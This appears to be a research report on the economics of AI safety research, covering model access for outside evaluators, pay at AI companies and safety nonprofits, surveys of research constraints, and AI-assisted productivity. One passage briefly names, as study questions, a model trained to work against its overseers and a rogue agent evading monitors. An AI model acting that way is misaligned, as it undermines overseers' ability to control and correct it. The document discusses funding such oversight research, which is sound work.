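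Open-weight models are slightly behind the best private ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated the gap at three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek has an interest in making the gap look small. If its estimate is right, and the time horizons of the best models double every 3.6 months, V4 could do tasks about a third to a half as long as the best models could.

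Open-weight models are further behind the models that companies use internally than behind the ones they have released. If a company uses a model for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model three to six months behind the public frontier is five to eight months behind what the company has. During those two months, outsiders can study the new model's dangers only if they have an agreement with the company.

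The delay often doesn't matter for research on general mechanisms, such as how training on bad advice spreads misbehaviour. A team can also use an open-weight model to prepare for scarce access. Transluce, for example, can run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, and a team that has already debugged its software on an open-weight model will waste less of its six weeks.

Open-weight models are a poor substitute when the question is about a particular company. Researchers can't use them to find out whether OpenAI's training rewarded a model for working against its overseers, which requires OpenAI's training records, or whether Anthropic's monitors would catch a rogue agent. They also can't use them to find out whether the newest private model has an ability that no open-weight model has yet.

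### Whether access has become scarcer since 2024

A few established evaluators have much wider access than they did in 2024. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given METR, Apollo and others early versions of its o3 model. By 2026 four companies were sharing internal models with METR, and two were bringing evaluators into their offices. METR's list of updates contains no reviews of a particular company's models or safety work in 2024, two in 2025 and eight between March and November 2026. The list leaves out the o3 tests, but a few missing entries would not explain an increase this large.

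More access is not always enough access, as the testers who had to share one connection to an unreleased model found.

Researchers outside this group have gained from cheaper tokens and better open-weight models, but the terms for using the newest private models have become stricter in some ways. METR notes that the kind of access researchers have matters more than it used to, because some models now come with identity checks or limits on use. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, which is a drawback for evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret.

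The gap between what insiders and outsiders can do has therefore probably grown, even though both can do more than they could in 2024. How long insiders will keep their advantage is uncertain. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks. If a donor waits two years to support such work, the companies may have expanded access or ended it by then.

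## Pay at AI companies and at safety nonprofits

In the examples so far, a researcher earns $10,000 a month. Some well-known safety nonprofits now offer two to four times as much, and AI companies offer even more, mostly in shares. Both often want to hire the same people, so the cost of safety research depends partly on how closely nonprofits have to match what the companies pay.

### Average pay at OpenAI and Anthropic

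OpenAI's stock-based compensation (pay in company shares) averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The total for its roughly 4,000 employees was about $6 billion, which Fore puts at 46.2% of revenue. In 2024 the total was $4.4 billion, which was 119% of revenue and more than five times the 2023 total (Muppidi, *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*). Google's average stock-based compensation per employee was about $250,000 in today's money around the time it went public in 2004.

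Outsiders can't check the $1.5 million against a public filing, because OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially in June 2026 and later decided not to go public this year. But its British subsidiary has to publish accounts. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that the subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, or about £2.3 million each (roughly $3 million). Shares made up £168 million of this, or about £1.5 million per person (roughly $2 million). This is more than the reported worldwide average, so that average is at least plausible.

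Wages and salaries at the subsidiary averaged £794,000, far above the salaries OpenAI advertises. One-off bonuses may explain part of the difference. According to CTech, OpenAI gave its research and engineering teams bonuses in August 2025, and some people received several million dollars.

Anthropic has disclosed more, because it filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the main figures from the filing. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. It spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier. Stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million.

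An amended filing in November added the third quarter, when personnel cost $1.7 billion. Kabir (2026) put this at $106,920 per employee per month in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. According to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), $1.1 billion of the total was stock-based compensation, and the rest was salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. The half-year and third-quarter costs add up to about $4.85 billion, which is consistent with the $4.8 billion IT之家 gives for the nine months.

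| Anthropic's cost per employee, third quarter of 2026 | Per month | At a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $69,000 | $830,000 |
| Salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax | $38,000 | $450,000 |
| Total | $107,000 | $1.28 million |

These averages are the quarter's spending divided by the number of staff at the end of the quarter, so they are slightly too low if the company was still growing quickly.

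### Why the averages mislead

The expense a company records for employees' shares rarely equals what the shares are worth when employees earn them. Under American accounting rules, a company normally values shares on the day it grants them, then spreads that expense over the years in which the employee earns them. If a company grants an employee $400,000 in shares, earned evenly over four years, it records an expense of $100,000 a year. If the share price has tripled by the second year, the employee earns shares worth $300,000 that year, but the recorded expense is still $100,000.

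Anthropic's shares have risen so much that early employees have probably gained far more than the expense suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to the same rise, because the company had to record a higher value for notes that were in effect already shares. However, shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Anthropic's ordinary shares had no public market before the offering (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). An employee who had to wait for the listing could have lost part of the gain if the price had fallen first.

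A few very large pay packages can also raise the average far above what most people get. If one employee in a hundred received $50 million and the rest received $500,000, the average would be $995,000, nearly twice what the others received. Real pay is at least this uneven in some places. Kabir mentions a researcher whose package from Meta was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year.

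The averages also cover staff in every occupation, including sales, law and recruiting. OpenAI's British subsidiary does both research and commercial work, and attributed only £117.8 million of its costs to research and development. Some of its researchers could earn much more than £2.3 million, and some of its other staff much less.

A job advertisement is a better guide to what a company would offer a particular kind of researcher, at least for salary. OpenAI has advertised a salary of $295,000 to $500,000 for an alignment researcher, plus shares. It didn't state the value of the shares, which may be worth more than the salary. Tim Tully, an investor quoted by Fore, said that research scientists at a well-funded startup can get grants of $2 million to $4 million.

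### Why companies pay a few researchers so much

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of researchers' yearly pay. A postdoctoral researcher earns about $50,000, many researchers at frontier companies earn more than $1 million, and a few earn over $30 million. Epoch argues that the best-paid researchers could be only slightly better than a postdoc, even though they earn hundreds of times as much.

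The argument comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen, who called it the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people can't do the same job together. Popular musicians meet both conditions, because a recording can reach any number of listeners and a fan of one singer won't be satisfied with two slightly worse ones. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so the best plumbers don't earn hundreds of times as much as the average plumber.

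AI researchers at large companies seem to meet both conditions too. The same few models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so one improvement reaches all of them. Epoch illustrates the second condition with a company that has enough chips for only ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher learns something useful from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to learn the same two things. If the third insight is worth $20 million to the company, it could pay the superstar up to $20 million more without losing money.

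Competition between the companies raises pay further, since each may believe a small lead is worth trillions of dollars. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Epoch acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure a researcher's quality, so it is hard to say how much of the pay gap comes from each cause.

If Epoch is right, a nonprofit that loses its first-choice candidate to a company may not lose much research, because the second choice could be nearly as good for a small fraction of the pay. This would be less true of evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic gave access to six METR staff, so METR can't make up for a weaker team by sending more people. Limits on access therefore give nonprofits a reason to pay more for the best people, much as limits on chips do for companies.

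### Salaries at safety nonprofits

METR's job advertisements give the longest run of salary figures. They include METR (2026), a March advertisement for general technical staff, and two from around August, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* and *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*, from about January 2025, provides a comparison. All the salary ranges exclude benefits.

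| Date | Organisation | Post | Salary range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About early 2024 | METR | Research scientist | $158,000–365,000 | $262,000 |
| About early 2024 | METR | Research engineer | $180,000–420,000 | $300,000 |
| About January 2025 | Transluce | Research scientist or engineer | $250,000–500,000 | $375,000 |
| About November 2025 | METR | Senior research engineer or scientist | $257,795–450,885 | $354,000 |
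| About March 2026 | METR | Technical staff, research | $250,000–450,000 | $350,000 |
| March 2026 | METR | Technical staff, mainly evaluations | $285,548–503,116 | $394,000 |
| About August 2026 | METR | Technical staff, evaluations | $286,000–503,000 | $394,500 |
| August 2026 | METR | Cyberforensics specialist | $402,048–578,583 | $490,000 |

In both of the March advertisements, METR said it was willing to pay very experienced and exceptional researchers "much higher" salaries than the top of the listed range.

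METR has also improved its benefits. In a general job advertisement first posted in January 2023, it offered health and disability insurance and a mental health allowance. It described its pay, excluding equity, as competitive with other technology jobs in the San Francisco area. METR's *Careers* now compares its salaries with those of the top AI companies. The benefits now include matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary, 21 weeks of parental leave and two catered meals a day. METR's cost per employee has therefore probably risen faster than its salary ranges.

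Other nonprofits have offered much less, although the dates of their advertisements are uncertain. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco offered a research scientist $170,000 to $220,000. FAR AI's *Research Scientist* advertisement lists $80,000 to $175,000 for a job that can be done from anywhere in the world. Redwood Research in Berkeley once advertised a typical range of $100,000 to $170,000 for jobs that included several in operations. That advertisement is probably several years old, because it dates from when Redwood still ran Constellation, an office that safety groups share.

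Research groups also need managers and administrators, who are expensive to hire in Berkeley. In late 2024, METR offered $275,000 to $315,000 for a Head of People, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior candidate, and $150,000 to $200,000 for a Technical Recruiter. A donor who funds a researcher usually pays part of these salaries too.

Tax returns are a better record of what people actually earned. Most American charities must file a return called Form 990 each year, which lists their total wage bill and the pay of their leaders and best-paid employees. METR's returns are on ProPublica's public page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. But returns usually appear a year or more after the period they cover, which is a serious drawback when pay is changing quickly, and they don't give the salary of a typical researcher.

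### Budget per employee

Dividing a nonprofit's budget by its staff gives a fuller idea of what a donor has to pay. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, planned in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each. Its larger plan was $5.1 million for 16.02 staff, or about $318,000 each, so growth would not have lowered the cost per person.

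Forethought's figure includes overheads and programmes such as fellowships and events, so the average salary is well below $317,000. Forethought's research is mostly thinking and writing, and needs little computing. Even so, the donor's $100,000 would pay for less than four months of one person's work there.

METR's operating budget was $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page on a fundraising website. At $350,000 each, the midpoint of METR's salary ranges around the end of that year, this would have paid 23 people, with nothing left for offices, insurance or computing. Anthropic spent the same amount on its staff about every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

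Higher salaries also raise staff's share of the cost in the earlier examples. Three METR researchers working for two weeks on a time-horizon evaluation would cost about $49,000 at the current midpoint for evaluation staff, instead of $15,000 at $10,000 a month each. The tokens would also cost about $49,000 at the higher limit of 50 million per run. In a three-month fine-tuning project with $3,000 of computing, a researcher on METR's pay would be 97% of the cost, and a 10% pay rise would add almost $10,000.

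### Whether nonprofits have to match company pay

In a fundraising appeal, METR argued that it needs people who understand frontier research, because companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Many of these people could work at AI companies, so METR must compete with those companies to hire them. It called team growth its central constraint and said that fundraising limits recruitment to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay that AI companies are offering. If this is right, the same research costs donors more when companies raise pay.

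The companies can also afford to raise pay much more easily than nonprofits. IT之家 reports that personnel costs were only 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from more than twice its revenue in 2023. In the first half of 2026, the company spent nearly three times as much on computing and infrastructure as on staff. At a nonprofit that spends 80% of its budget on staff, a 50% pay rise for the same team would raise total costs by 40%.

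In an appeal to donors, METR said only that funding limits its recruitment "to some degree", though it had reason to stress its need for money. It has since secured $71 million in new commitments, enough for about 140 researcher-years at $500,000 each, including overheads. METR may now find it harder to recruit enough suitable researchers than to pay them.

METR's pay is strong evidence that nonprofits don't have to match everything companies offer. Its range for evaluation staff, $286,000 to $503,000, is almost identical to OpenAI's salary range for alignment researchers, but OpenAI also gives shares, which METR can't. If those shares were worth $830,000 a year, their average cost per employee at Anthropic, the METR job would pay about a third as much in total. METR would have to offer more than $1.2 million to match it.

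People may accept lower pay at a nonprofit because they believe in its mission or want more freedom to publish criticism of the companies. Some may think evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. However, not everyone METR hires would have received a company offer, so the difference in pay overstates what the average employee gives up. METR's payroll also leaves out people who turned it down for a company, who may be the people it most wanted to hire.

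Forgoing shares also gets harder as they become more valuable. Someone who would give up $200,000 a year for the mission might not give up $2 million. A nonprofit could then match company salaries and still lose candidates it would have hired a few years earlier. Part of the effect of company pay would be on the quality of the nonprofit's staff, which a donor who looked only at salaries would miss.

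### Cheaper places and less experienced staff

Nonprofits can save a lot by hiring outside the San Francisco area. FAR AI's range for remote research scientists goes up to $175,000, while METR's current range for evaluation staff starts at $286,000. Where a researcher lives makes little difference for fine-tuning studies on rented chips. A donor could pay for two or three such remote researchers for the price of one in Berkeley, if they are equally good.

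A cheaper city may not help safety groups hire the people AI companies most want. OpenAI's British accounts suggest that it also pays extremely well in London, where it signed a lease in April 2026 for an office with room for 544 people. A safety group there would still have to compete with it. Some work also has to happen near the companies. METR wants its technical staff in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, though it makes exceptions, and embedded evaluators may have to spend weeks in a company's offices.

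Judging from METR's recruiting, experienced researchers are harder to find than junior ones. METR offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role. It offered $285,548 to $428,581 for a cloud engineer with at least eight years' experience to run its evaluation systems, and still more for the cyberforensics specialist. METR would not need to offer these sums if MATS and other training programmes were already producing enough of the people it needs.

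Forethought, by contrast, was impressed by the applicants when it was recruiting research fellows, some of them senior, and worried that it wouldn't have the money to hire as many as it should. It works on strategy rather than engineering, so its applicants may have fewer well-paid alternatives at AI companies. With an extra grant, Forethought could plausibly have hired another researcher within months, while METR might have had to spend part of the same grant on raising its offer.

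Hiring cheaper junior staff only partly protects a group from the rising cost of senior people, because someone senior has to choose the juniors' projects and check their work. Suppose one senior researcher on $500,000 supervises four juniors on $150,000 each, so the team costs $1.1 million. A 20% raise for the senior researcher alone would increase that cost by 9%. If the senior researcher leaves for a company, the other four may get much less done until the group finds a replacement.

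### How fast nonprofit pay has risen

The midpoint of METR's advertised salary range rose about 12% a year, from $300,000 for research engineers in early 2024 to about $394,000 for evaluation staff in August 2026. The rise was about 18% a year from the 2024 midpoint for research scientists, which was $262,000. Both comparisons are reasonable because METR had merged its separate advertisements for researchers into one by March 2026. But the other research post it advertised in about March had a midpoint of only $350,000, which would make the rise about 8% a year for engineers and 15% for scientists.

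These rates probably partly reflect a change in the kind of person METR hires. The bottom of the engineers' range rose by 59%, from $180,000 to $286,000, while the top rose by only 20%. If METR had just raised everyone's pay, the two would have risen by similar percentages. It may have stopped advertising for less experienced people, which would raise the midpoint even if nobody's pay went up. The rise at the top, about 7% a year, may be closer to the increase for a given level of experience, but that figure is also uncertain because METR is willing to pay above the range.

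METR may also have been catching up with other employers. Transluce was already offering $250,000 to $500,000 around January 2025, and METR reached a similar range only in 2026. If so, METR's rate of increase would overstate how fast pay was rising across the field. Separating catch-up from field-wide growth would require several years of job advertisements from a second nonprofit.

These rates are also hard to compare with the growth of company pay. OpenAI's total stock-based compensation rose by about 36% between 2024 and 2025, and staff costs at its British subsidiary more than quadrupled, but both figures include the effect of hiring more people. Company pay for a given job has probably risen faster than METR's salaries, since share prices rose so much, but this can't be confirmed from the published totals.

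If METR's pay keeps rising by 8% to 18% a year, in two years the donor's $100,000 would buy 14% to 28% less of a METR researcher's time than it does now. If pay rises by 7% a year, it would buy about 13% less. Pay may rise more slowly at FAR AI and other groups that hire worldwide, because fewer of their applicants could move to a frontier company.

If AI companies' share prices fell in the next two years, jobs there would become less attractive, and nonprofits might not need to raise their offers for a while. High share prices could eventually help nonprofits too, because once employees can sell their shares, some will be rich enough to take a nonprofit job without caring much about the salary. They would be the kind of experienced people METR finds hard to hire, and a few dozen of them would make a large difference to a field this small.

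## What researchers say limits their work

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, a research centre at Georgetown University asked AI researchers in the United States what was holding back their work. Most of the researchers who replied were more worried about finding skilled people and good data than about computing. Policymakers' plans for a National AI Research Resource, with a budget of $2.25 billion, rested on the belief that researchers badly needed more computing.

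### The Georgetown survey

CSET, the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a report on the survey in 2023. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues presented the results at an AI conference in 2024, in the paper *Resource Democratization*. CSET's online archive of the questionnaire and analysis code, *Compute Survey 2022*, shows that both publications use the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence.

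The team collected the email addresses of 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate of about 1.7%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives response rates of 15% for its own 2023 survey of AI researchers and 4% for another large survey. It is hard to know which way the low rate biased the results. Researchers who were frustrated about computing may have been more likely to answer questions about it, while those with the least time may have ignored the email. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities.

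Some questions were about the project each respondent considered their most significant in the past five years. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". The wording favours talent, since almost every project needs skill but many don't need large amounts of compute. The answers also measure how important each resource was, not whether researchers had enough of it.

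52% of respondents said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if their current project's budget doubled. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

Respondents also reported how often a shortage of each input had led them to reject, revise or abandon projects in the past two years. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of computing, about as often as for lack of researchers.

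The heaviest users of computing were more worried than other respondents about having enough of it in future, had changed their plans more often for lack of it, and more often made it their top budget priority. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, although their chips may have been slower. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access.

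### Researchers who had already adapted

Gelles and Kinoshita had expected the survey to show much more concern about computing power. In an interview with AIhub, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they explained that academics with little computing power had already chosen subfields and projects that need little. One respondent said they had done this deliberately and that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas".

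If they are right, the survey is weak evidence that more computing wouldn't help. Suppose ten researchers want to study how a model's original training shapes it, and each project needs $170,000 of computing. Two get the money, and the other eight switch to fine-tuning studies that cost $3,000 each. Two years later, a survey asks whether they have recently rejected a project for lack of computing. The eight can truthfully say no, because they stopped considering such projects long ago. Only the two who got the money say yes, because they now want to train a larger model and can't afford to. The survey would show that 20% of the researchers were short of computing, even though the other 80% had given up the research they wanted to do because they couldn't afford it.

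Gelles and Kinoshita made the same qualification in the interview, saying more computing power might let researchers solve problems they can't now. It might also help people who have not yet chosen a subfield.

The survey could also understate the demand for staff, because researchers who can't hire an engineer may stop planning projects that need one. Heavy users of computing may prefer research that needs a lot of it, in which case their complaints don't show that their projects are more valuable. CSET itself warned that researchers might exaggerate the importance of people like themselves, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*.

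The survey also predates the long agent evaluations that can now use millions of tokens on a single attempt, so it is weak evidence of how researchers who run those evaluations would answer today.

### Academic computing since 2022

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower, a range that includes the midpoint. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so it may have attracted people who were already unhappy. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still used the survey's figures in November 2026, which suggests that good newer ones are scarce.

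Four chips are enough for some safety research but far too few for the rest. They provide 96 GPU-hours a day, so the 200 fine-tuning runs described earlier, which need 67 to 250 GPU-hours in total, would take about one to three days. Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch would take 150 days, even if all four chips were H100s. An academic with this equipment would probably not even consider training such a model, which is the kind of adaptation Gelles and Kinoshita described.

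Published papers show that academic projects use more GPUs than they used to, but the growth has been limited. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from three leading conferences on language processing. The share of papers using a single GPU fell over time and the share using 3 to 16 rose, while papers using more than 64 remained rare. These figures cover only papers that report their chips, and fewer than half of the papers at each conference gave both the type and the number.

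### What safety researchers say

Few surveys of safety researchers have covered computing power. Some years ago, the organiser of an online poll asked alignment researchers how useful extra computing power would be, to find out whether a shared cluster was worth building. The organiser doesn't seem to have published the results.

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. It concluded that a major bottleneck for technical groups was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even groups with money to hire could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before supervision suffered. They therefore looked for people who could already work independently, which left many promising juniors without a job.

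AI tools may be making the shortage worse. Interviewees said that senior engineers recognise when an AI system has designed a program badly, while juniors often accept its work and produce code that someone has to rewrite. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions.

These interviews are good evidence that supervision is scarce, but not that it is scarcer than compute. MATS asked people involved in hiring about hiring, so it was bound to hear mostly about staff. Its report also ends with an appeal for donations, although the main finding isn't especially flattering to a programme that trains mostly junior people. An April 2026 review of posts about AI safety talent reached similar conclusions, but it relied heavily on MATS, so it adds little independent support.

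*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed and interviewed researchers in AI safety and ethics about the obstacles to research with human participants. On average, they ranked lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of funding and then access to participants. The ranking didn't differ significantly between disciplines. But time and money are hard to separate, because a grant can pay for an assistant or free a researcher from teaching. One interviewee had to give up a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI after losing a major grant.

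Claims about shortages of computing and model access come mostly from experts' judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that independent researchers and small organisations often lack the computing and money to study training methods as effectively as AI companies do. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security, suggests that scarce talent and limited access to advanced models may explain why some topics get little research. This is the paper's interpretation, and it doesn't say which factor matters more.

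### What researchers ask funders for

Grant applications might be better evidence than surveys, because applicants have to decide what they want. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 small grants, mostly to people who had taken or helped teach its AI safety courses. Most of the grants paid for computing and model use, typically a few hundred dollars each. At $3 per GPU-hour, $300 would buy 100 hours, enough for a small fine-tuning study.

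The rules in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* typically ruled out paying applicants for their time or buying them a laptop, so people asked for things that the scheme would pay for. Their requests therefore don't show that newcomers need computing more than anything else. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes grants to individuals, does pay for time. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, published by the fund, lists a six-month stipend for independent safety research among typical borderline applications.

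Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months through its 2025 request for proposals, and had substantially more available if it received enough good applications. This suggests that good proposals were scarcer than money, at least for that funder, although a funder that wants applications has reason to sound generous.

### Demand for free computing

Researchers want free computing. The Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, runs a cluster of 256 A100 chips for safety research, which could supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, new outside applications are open only to researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. CAIS said on its application form that capacity was limited and that the cluster was mainly for professors.

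In 2025, Canada's national computing scheme, which serves all the sciences, granted 31% of the GPU time and 85% of the storage that researchers requested (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). Applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, so 31% probably overstates the shortage. But they could exaggerate their storage needs too, and both resources were free, so the large difference suggests that GPUs really were scarcer.

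Demand for free computing doesn't show how much researchers would pay for it, or how much they would achieve with it. A researcher might accept 1,000 free GPU-hours for an experiment that isn't worth $3,000. Free computing can also go unused. In the discussion of the alignment poll, one commenter said that Google was giving researchers chip time worth over $50,000 a month, but that many couldn't use it because related services would have cost them up to $500 a month. *After the Award* (2026) describes a similar problem with ten schemes that offer academics AI models or computing. A university may receive credits or accounts that its researchers can't activate or use with their data, and these can still count as access in the scheme's statistics.

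Competition for AI safety grants is strong. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offered up to £1 million per project, and the UK government announced up to £5 million of cloud computing credits alongside the money. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 60 of more than 800 applications succeeded, or at most 7.5%. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications for 20 earlier grants of up to £200,000 for protecting society from AI risks, a success rate below 7%. Because the rates are similar, there is no sign here that the offer of computing made the Alignment Project unusually popular.

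A low success rate also doesn't prove that hundreds of good projects lacked money. The institute screened out nearly 700 of the Alignment Project's applicants on grounds such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. It invited 101 to submit full proposals and funded more than half of those. Some of the rejected projects may have been good, but more money wouldn't have helped the weakest ones.

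### From a shortage to the value of a dollar

Even if researchers correctly identify their main shortage, it may not be the best thing for a donor to buy. That depends on how much an extra unit of each input would add to the research, divided by its price:

extra research per dollar = extra research from one more unit ÷ price of that unit

A team can reasonably say that people are its main shortage even when extra money would add more if spent on computing. Suppose another month of a senior researcher's time would add twice as much to a project as another 1,000 GPU-hours. At the pay METR now advertises for evaluation staff, the month costs about $33,000, while the GPU-hours cost $3,000. A dollar spent on computing would then add more than five times as much as a dollar spent on the researcher's time.

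The advantage of buying compute wouldn't last, because somebody has to design the experiments and read the results, and after a few thousand GPU-hours the team might have no time to use more. A large enough grant would then do more good as a salary. The donor's $100,000 is an awkward amount because it would buy about 33,000 GPU-hours but only three months of an experienced researcher's time, and few such researchers would leave a permanent job for that.

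Surveys also can't yet show whether any of these shortages is getting worse, because researchers have not answered the same questions year after year. MATS presented its interviews as an update to a 2024 report, but it didn't systematically check whether that report's predictions had come true.

A funder could learn more by offering successful applicants a choice between $10,000 in cash and $15,000 in computing credits. Applicants who chose the credits would value them at more than two thirds of their price, while those who chose the cash would probably have a more urgent use for it. To find out what the computing produced, the funder could take a group of equally promising applicants, give extra credits to some of them by lottery, and compare their research with the others' a year or two later.

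## Whether AI assistance makes research cheaper

If AI tools let one researcher do the work of several, a safety group can get more research for its money even as its salaries and computing bills rise. The fine-tuning project described earlier needed three months of one person's time at $10,000 a month and $3,000 of computing, so one researcher can finish four such projects in a year. Suppose a coding agent halves the time each project takes and uses $3,000 worth of tokens per project, and the researcher gets a 20% raise.

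| One researcher's year | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Studies finished | 4 | 8 |
| Pay | $120,000 | $144,000 |
| Chips | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Agent's tokens | $0 | $24,000 |
| Total | $132,000 | $192,000 |
| Cost per study | $33,000 | $24,000 |

The group's yearly spending rises by 45%, but its cost per study falls by 27%. Chips and tokens together grow from 9% of the budget to 25%, so the group has more reason to care about their prices.

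AI assistance saves much less on projects that spend most of their money on computing. The comparison of four models trained from scratch cost $170,000 in computing and $30,000 in pay, so halving the staff time would save at most 7.5% of the total.

The example assumes that an agent halves the work. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from programmers, and it is mixed.

### Trials with programmers

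METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. According to METR (2026), those ten finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers in 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

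METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial left out the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Some participants worked on other things while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

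*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers in earlier randomised trials finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. A safety researcher writing a small experiment from scratch may be closer to those trials than to METR's, whose participants were working on existing projects. METR's 19% slowdown is a poor guide to research costs now because it was measured with tools from early 2025, but nobody has produced an equally good estimate for newer ones.

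Surveys give much higher figures. Workers estimated that AI roughly doubled their productivity in METR's research, and roughly quadrupled it in Anthropic's own report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Both organisations urged great caution about these figures. People judge such gains badly, and they may also be answering different questions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, how much more value they created with AI, not how much time they saved. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week. That counts as a large time saving, but the researcher might never have bothered to build it by hand.

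### Why more code doesn't mean as much more research

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer, which the company reached in ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept rising with practice and doubled after about nine months of use.

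Smaller pull requests don't explain the increase, because pull requests got larger, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of it. But the developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With the strictest controls, it was about 1.5 times. The company also paid for AI tools without any limit on tokens, which few nonprofits could do, and He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for the industry. The gain was concentrated in newer code and hardly appeared in old code, which slightly favors safety researchers because they often write new programs for each experiment.

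The extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment, while automated tools did more of the checking. The company later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so the code doesn't seem to have got worse. Research has less protection against careless review, because customers usually notice when a bug breaks a product, but researchers can mistake the effect of a bug for a discovery.

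The number of finished products may also rise more slowly than the amount of code, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and fix what goes wrong. When code is easier to write, people write more of it for each release, including features they would previously have skipped.

Economists have a simple way to model this. Suppose output depends on code and on everything else, and that each matters in proportion to the time people used to spend on it:

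output = codeᵝ × other work¹⁻ᵝ

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa applied this formula to Anthropic, which had reported that its staff produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa tried other standard formulas, and all of them gave more than a doubling, but others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

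The formula gives a much smaller gain for people who code less. If a safety researcher spends a quarter of their time coding, producing eight times as much code multiplies their output by about 1.7 (8^0.25). A theorist who hardly codes would gain almost nothing this way, though AI might help with the theory itself.

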